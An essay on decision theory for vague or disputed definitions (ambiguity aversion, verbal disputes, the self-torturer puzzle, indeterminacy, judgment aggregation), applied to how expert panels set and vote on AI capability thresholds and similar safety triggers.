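Ambiguity aversion is substantially weaker when people price each bet separately than when they choose between a clear bet and an ambiguous one. Officials who see a well-understood option next to an ambiguous one may therefore react more strongly against the ambiguous one than if they had judged it alone.

Burghart, Epper and Fehr (2015), in *The Ambiguity Triangle*, measured the strength of people's attitudes to ambiguity. They gave 203 people a series of choices in which they could trade guaranteed chances of a good or a bad outcome for unspecified chances. About 60% showed the same attitude to ambiguity throughout. Of these, 48% were averse, 30% were close to neutral and 22% sought ambiguity out. The remaining 40% became more averse as the good outcome became more likely.

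The averse group was only mildly averse. In the weighted best-and-worst rule, its α was about 0.58, compared with 0.52 for the neutral group and 0.40 for the seekers. Maxmin would require an α of 1. People may respond differently to disasters than to small laboratory prizes, but these figures give little support to maxmin as a description of ordinary caution. Faced with an expected loss between 5 and 40, all three groups would pay 10 to remove it, but only the averse and neutral groups would pay 22.

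A public body shouldn't necessarily be averse to ambiguity, even if most people are. Sevim and Felder cite the economist Marc Fleurbaey's argument that regulators should not let anxiety about uncertainty affect their decisions. They add that a doctor may reasonably respect one patient's dislike of ambiguity, but when public insurance pays, the extra caution uses money that could have helped other patients. That argument is strongest for a body that makes hundreds of similar decisions, because its errors in different disputes partly cancel out and people experience the average result. It is weaker for a decision about a catastrophe that could happen only once.

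## Decision theory for disputed definitions

Every rule for combining disputed probabilities assumes that the experts are estimating the chance of the same event. Analysts A and B were estimating different events, because A counted mild trouble as a crossing and B counted only a catastrophe. Averaging A's 0.6 and B's 0.02 would give 0.31, which isn't an estimate of the chance of either event. A committee could also put weights on the definitions, treating the right definition as another unknown, or it could stop using the disputed word and estimate the harm directly.

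### Weights on definitions

Assigning probabilities to the possible definitions of a word makes sense when somebody else will eventually decide what it means. Suppose a law fines a company $1 million for breaking its own safety policy, and the company's lawyers estimate a 30% chance that a court would read the policy as requiring safeguards that cost $200,000. The expected fine without the safeguards is $300,000, so the company should pay for them. The 30% is a prediction of how a court would rule, and the lawyers can improve it by studying earlier judgments.

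The meaning of a weight is less clear if nobody will ever rule on the definition. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, the philosopher Robert Williams imagines someone who may have promised at a party to vote for Mary. They remember exactly what they said, but the words were ambiguous, and they may have been too drunk to make a promise. More evidence would not help, because they already know all the relevant facts. If those facts don't settle whether they promised, a "50% chance" that they did does not seem to be a chance of anything.

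Timothy Williamson's theory of vagueness, epistemicism, offers a way to keep the weights. It holds that words such as "heap" and "promise" have exact boundaries that nobody can know. The boundaries depend on how the whole community uses each word, and slightly different usage would have moved them, so even a correct guess would be lucky. If Williamson is right, doubt about a borderline case is ordinary uncertainty, though it is hard to believe that a single grain of sand turns a pile into a heap.

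Even then, averaging may not be legitimate. Suppose one option is worth 1 if it keeps a promise and 0 if it doesn't, while another is worth 0.8 for certain. Someone who gives each possibility a weight of one-half gets 0.5 for the first option and chooses the second. But Williams thinks uncertainty about moral principles, unlike uncertainty about facts, should not enter the average. If the doubt about the promise is a doubt about moral principles, the first option is worth either 1 or 0, and the person cannot know which option to choose. Williams leans towards treating doubts about whether an act keeps a promise as factual, but knows of no compelling argument either way.

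The standard theory of rational choice also fits disputes over definitions poorly. Drechsler (2012) explains in *Rationality, Decisions and Large Worlds* that the theory requires people to turn all their doubt about what to do into doubt about which state of the world is the true one. But people who dispute a definition may already agree completely about the state of the world.

Choosing a definition can also mean choosing whom to protect. Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, distinguish uncertainty about norms, which a system could in principle reduce by learning, from indeterminacy, where no standard or consensus exists yet. They argue that mathematics alone cannot settle what "safe" means for an AI system, and that the people it affects should help decide. If they are right, a weight of 40% on one definition may be a political choice that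 looks like an estimate. Their approach is slow, though, and a regulator will often need a provisional definition before the discussion ends.

### Doing without the word

A and B can avoid most of this by listing possible outcomes instead of crossings. Suppose they compare notes and accept the following figures.

| Outcome | Probability | Loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
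| Mild trouble | 0.58 | 5 | 2.9 |
| Catastrophe | 0.02 | 1,000 | 20 |

The total is 22.9 and acting costs 10, so they should act. A can still call the last two rows a crossing, and B only the last one. Weighting their definitions would have been a mistake here, because the expected harm is the same whatever "crossing" means.

This only works if the losses can be measured on one scale, and disputes about values may reappear in choosing that scale. Williams gives the example of a donor who must choose between a charity for the homeless and one for the arts. The donor may know exactly how much good each gift would do, while there is no fact about how much art is worth one night of shelter. *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values* (Williams 2016) defends treating such conflicts in general as indeterminacy. The philosopher Ruth Chang disagrees, but on either view more data would not settle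 how to weigh the two goods against each other.

A committee often doesn't need an exact rate. In the table, acting is worthwhile if the loss from a catastrophe is above 355, since 0.02 × 355 + 2.9 = 10. Members who put the loss at 500 and members who put it at 50,000 can therefore agree to act without settling their difference.

### Barring the word

David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), offers a test for how much of a disagreement is only about language. He starts with an example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and people argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Everybody agrees about how the man and the squirrel moved, so distinguishing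 the two meanings ends the argument.

Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about what some word means. His method has three steps:

1. Bar the contested word.
2. Look for a sentence without that word about which the parties still disagree, where this disagreement is part of the original one and is not itself verbal.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute is at least partly about something real, and the parties can argue about that sentence instead. If there isn't, the dispute was probably verbal.

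If the new sentence contains another suspicious word, the people in the dispute can bar that too. When they are arguing about what something is, Chalmers suggests replacing the disputed word with two new ones, one for each definition.

Separating two senses of "imminent" shows that the dispute over Israel's strikes in June 2025 is about the law, not just the word. An attack is "imminent-1" if it is about to begin, and "imminent-2" if the defender is about to lose its last chance to stop it. Schmitt and Opinio Juris could agree that no Iranian nuclear attack was imminent-1 and even, for the sake of argument, that one was imminent-2. They would still disagree about whether the law lets a state strike when an attack is only imminent-2.

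A verbal dispute may still matter. Chalmers points out that people often have to settle what a word means to know whether somebody has broken a law, a contract or a promise. The dispute over "in conjunction with" in OpenAI's policy was of this kind. A company that has already made a promise can't drop a troublesome word the way a committee choosing its own trigger can.

The test can also fail when people have no other words for their disagreement. If a language had only one moral term, "good", people barred from using it could not express a moral disagreement they still had. Chalmers thinks such cases are rare in English. "Unacceptable" may be close to such a case, because two people could agree on the likely deaths and financial damage from an AI model and still disagree about whether anyone should accept the risk. A chair who bars the word and hears no further disagreement about facts should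 not conclude that the two members agree.

### Steps too small to matter

Agreeing on what a word means does not always settle where it stops applying. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn (1990) described a person who wears a device that gives a constant electric shock, with a dial that sets its strength. *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, by Tenenbaum and Raffman, discusses a version in which the person earns $100,000 for each turn of the dial and can never turn it back. Neighbouring settings feel the same, so another turn always looks worthwhile. But after enough turns the pain is unbearable, and the person would gladly return all the money to be back at zero.

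"Most of us are like [the self-torturer] in one way or another," Quinn wrote in a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013). His examples include one more bite of food and one more puff of a cigarette. Many safety thresholds have the same structure. One more kilogram of enriched uranium or one slightly more capable AI model rarely seems worth a crisis.

Philosophy, et cetera (2016), a blog, responds that if the total harm of 100 steps outweighs the total benefit, at least one step must have done more harm than good. Suppose each step brings a benefit of 1, while the first does 0.02 of harm, the second 0.04, and so on. After 100 steps, the total harm is 101 and the total benefit is 100. The person should have stopped at about step 50, after which each step does more harm than good. Nobody would notice an extra 0.02 of harm, but there is still a best stopping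 point, and better measurement could help to find it.

Tenenbaum and Raffman reject this. They think a person offered only one turn may always take the money, whatever their current level of pain. Their example is Barry, who already has back pain and is offered $100,000 for one injection that will worsen it imperceptibly. It would be odd to tell him that he must refuse because his pain is at level 51. If a turn is acceptable on its own at every level, no particular turn in the series can be the mistake.

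Tenenbaum and Raffman also consider a smoker for whom each cigarette gives the same pleasure and carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. Standard theory seems to allow only two policies, always smoking or never smoking. They find this implausible, because someone who smokes a few cigarettes and then gives up seems perfectly rational. The standard answer is easier to accept for a public body. Suppose each launch of some kind carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster. A hundred launches carry a chance of about 9.5% and bring a hundred times the benefit. If that combination is unacceptable and the launches are all alike, the regulator should question its approval of the first one.

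### A line with no exact place

Tenenbaum and Raffman's solution is to judge the whole series as well as each step. Someone writing a book is required to work enough over the whole period to finish it, but no single hour is essential. At any given moment the writer is permitted to work, even if reading the newspaper looks more appealing, but is not required to. The self-torturer must likewise end up with an acceptable combination of money and pain, and may stop at any of several settings, none of which is the best. A person who goes too far has acted irrationally overall, although no particular turn of the dial was irrational.

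Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, replies that Tenenbaum and Raffman have not escaped a much older puzzle, the sorites, or paradox of the heap. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet removing them all obviously does. If the self-torturer's problem is only another example of this puzzle, it is no reason to revise the theory of rational choice. On either view, a person who waits for a step that is clearly too far will stop too late.

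Quinn advised choosing a reasonable stopping point beforehand and keeping to it. If anything from 20 to 30 would be reasonable, it is reasonable to choose 25 even though nobody can show that it is better than 26, because the alternative is to have no stopping point and probably end in agony.

It is harder to explain why the person should *keep* to 25. Michael Bratman argued that someone who abandons the plan at 25 can expect to slide all the way to the end and regret it. Tenenbaum and Raffman ask why a rational person should expect that, since they could simply stop at 26, with more money and no noticeable extra pain. This argument is persuasive for one fully rational person. But they concede that some people may be able to stop only where they had planned to, and many institutions seem to be in that position. The officials who have to stop at 26 may not be those who planned to stop at 25,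 and whoever gained from the first extension will probably ask for another. The case for a fixed line therefore depends largely on how institutions behave.

### Choosing when the facts run out

*Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (Williams, 2014) examines in more detail how someone might choose when there is no fact to discover. In its example, Alpha enters a machine called the Cabinet and a person named Omega comes out, so changed that it is indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha. Alpha cares only about himself. Before he enters, a broker offers him an investment that will make Omega rich but will take the money Alpha would have spent on a last party.

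| | Omega is Alpha | Omega is someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Refuse | +10 | −90 |

If Alpha had an even chance of surviving, he would average the columns, get 0 for investing and −40 for refusing, and invest. But he can't do this when it is indeterminate whether he survives, because he then has no such chance to use in the average.

Williams calls each acceptable way of making a vague matter precise a *sharpening*. He explores a rule that lets Alpha do whatever is best on at least one sharpening, so Alpha may either invest or refuse. Alpha should choose at random, with the odds depending on how many sharpenings favour each option.

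Once Alpha has chosen, he is no longer free to change his mind. Suppose he invests, and the broker then offers to cancel the deal for half his money back. Accepting looks permissible on its own, because it is best if Omega is someone else. But Alpha would then end up with +5 or −95, which is worse on both sharpenings than the +10 or −90 he would have had by refusing at the start. Williams therefore requires later choices to fit the sharpenings that supported the earlier ones. A panel could make the same mistake by reading "significant help" broadly in spring, paying to build protections, and then reading it narrowly in autumn and dismantling them. New evidence would be a good reason to change course, but not a mere shift in how the panel prefers to read the phrase.

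Less attractively, the rule forbids compromise. Williams discusses a patient on the border between life and death whom doctors could give excellent but expensive treatment, cheap but mediocre treatment, or none. Suppose the excellent treatment is worth 100 if the patient is alive and −100 if the patient is dead, the cheap treatment is worth 70 if alive and −20 if dead, and no treatment is worth 0 either way. If the patient is equally likely to be alive or dead, the cheap treatment is best, with an average value of 25. But if it is indeterminate whether the patient is alive, the rule excludes the cheap treatment because it is not the best option on either sharpening.

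A safety panel should hesitate to adopt this rule. It applies when the value of an outcome depends on how someone resolves the vagueness, as Alpha's concern for Omega does. An AI model does the same damage whether or not the term "Critical" applies to it, so the panel can estimate that damage and choose a moderate precaution if that works best.

Williams's model also suggests how a panel might drift. Suppose 99 colour patches run from nearly red to nearly orange, and the boundary could fall in any of 100 places. Patch 91 counts as red on nine of these boundaries, so someone who sees it alone has a 9% chance of calling it red. But if that person has started at the red end and called the first 90 patches red, only ten boundaries are consistent with those answers. Patch 91 is red on nine of the ten, so the chance rises to 90%. Williams warns that real people may not behave exactly like this.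 Still, a panel that compares each new AI model only with the last one it approved is in a similar position. It could instead compare the new model with a fixed example, or ask some reviewers who don't know the earlier verdicts.

### Voting on the reasons or the verdict

Even when each expert has a clear view, a panel can reach two different answers from the same opinions. Suppose a company's threshold applies if an AI model gives novices real help with a weapon *and* that help is the kind the policy meant. Three experts vote.

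| | The model gives real help | That help is the kind meant | The model has crossed the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Expert 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each expert's views are consistent, but the panel's majority votes are not, because the panel accepts both conditions by two votes to one and rejects the conclusion that follows from them by the same margin. Experts 2 and 3 both deny that the model has crossed the threshold, but each rejects a different condition, which the other two panel members accept.

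Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem goes beyond majority voting. They considered procedures that accept any consistent set of individual views, give every member the same influence, and decide each proposition in the same way, using only the members' views on that proposition. No such procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group verdicts. A panel therefore has to relax at least one of these requirements, usually by voting only on the conditions and deducing the verdict, or by voting only on the verdict.

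Whether the panel votes on each condition or on the overall verdict affects how often it makes each kind of mistake. Suppose each expert judges each condition correctly 70% of the time, independently of the others. If the model meets both conditions, a panel that votes on the conditions recognises this about 61% of the time, compared with 49% for a panel that votes on the verdict. If the model meets only one condition, voting on the conditions raises a false alarm about 17% of the time, compared with 11% for voting on the verdict. Voting on the conditions is therefore better when a missed danger would be much worse than a false alarm. It also gives outsiders reasons they can check, whereas a bare count, like the WHO committee's nine to six on mpox, does not show which condition failed.

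That calculation assumes that both questions have right answers. There is a right answer about whether the model gives real help, and experts in biology are well placed to judge it. But there may be no right answer about what kind of help the policy meant, and biologists have no special authority on that question. It would be better if whoever is responsible for the policy first defined the kind of help it covers, with examples, and the experts then voted only on what the model can do.

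The panel should also choose its procedure before it knows the opinions, because in a case like this one the choice of procedure determines the result. Voting on conditions gives members a reason to misreport their views. If Expert 2 wants the model released and dishonestly votes "no" on the first condition, that condition would fail by two votes to one. Asking members to explain each answer in writing makes misreporting harder, though not impossible.

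### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Even when a panel is unanimous, its members may support the same action for reasons that cannot all be true. Philippe Mongin called this *spurious unanimity*. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler illustrated it in 2004 with two men who both want to fight a duel only because each is confident of winning.

A vaguely worded trigger can attract the same kind of support. Suppose two members of a panel must choose between an exact number and the phrase "significant help". One wants a trigger that catches most AI models and is 90% sure that people will read the phrase broadly. The other wants a trigger that catches very few and is 90% sure that they will read it narrowly. Compared with the exact number, each gains 10 if the phrase gets their preferred reading and loses 20 if it doesn't. Each therefore expects to gain:

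0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7

They both vote for the phrase. But whichever reading prevails, one gains 10 and the other loses 20, so together they end up worse off than they would with the number.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler concluded that a group should be bound by its members' unanimity only where they also agree on the relevant probabilities. A panel applying this rule would need to collect members' estimates and values separately, as well as their recommendations.

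The danger is smaller if the members want the same things. When every expert puts the probability of a given loss above the cost-loss ratio, any weighted average of their figures is above it too. Even so, their agreement can vanish once they share their evidence. Suppose one expert has found the model's laboratory advice useless but fears its help with planning, while another has found its help with planning useless but fears its laboratory advice. Both vote for strict filters. If both sets of tests are sound, together they have ruled out both dangers, but a vote alone won't reveal this, so the experts need to compare reasons first.

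People can support the same limit for different but compatible reasons. The governments that supported Iran's 3.67% enrichment limit out of different fears could all have been right. To find out whether its members agree on the definition or only on the wording, a panel can describe ten hypothetical models before it adopts a text and ask each member separately which ones should set off the trigger. If one member names nine and another names two, the panel still has to settle the definition.
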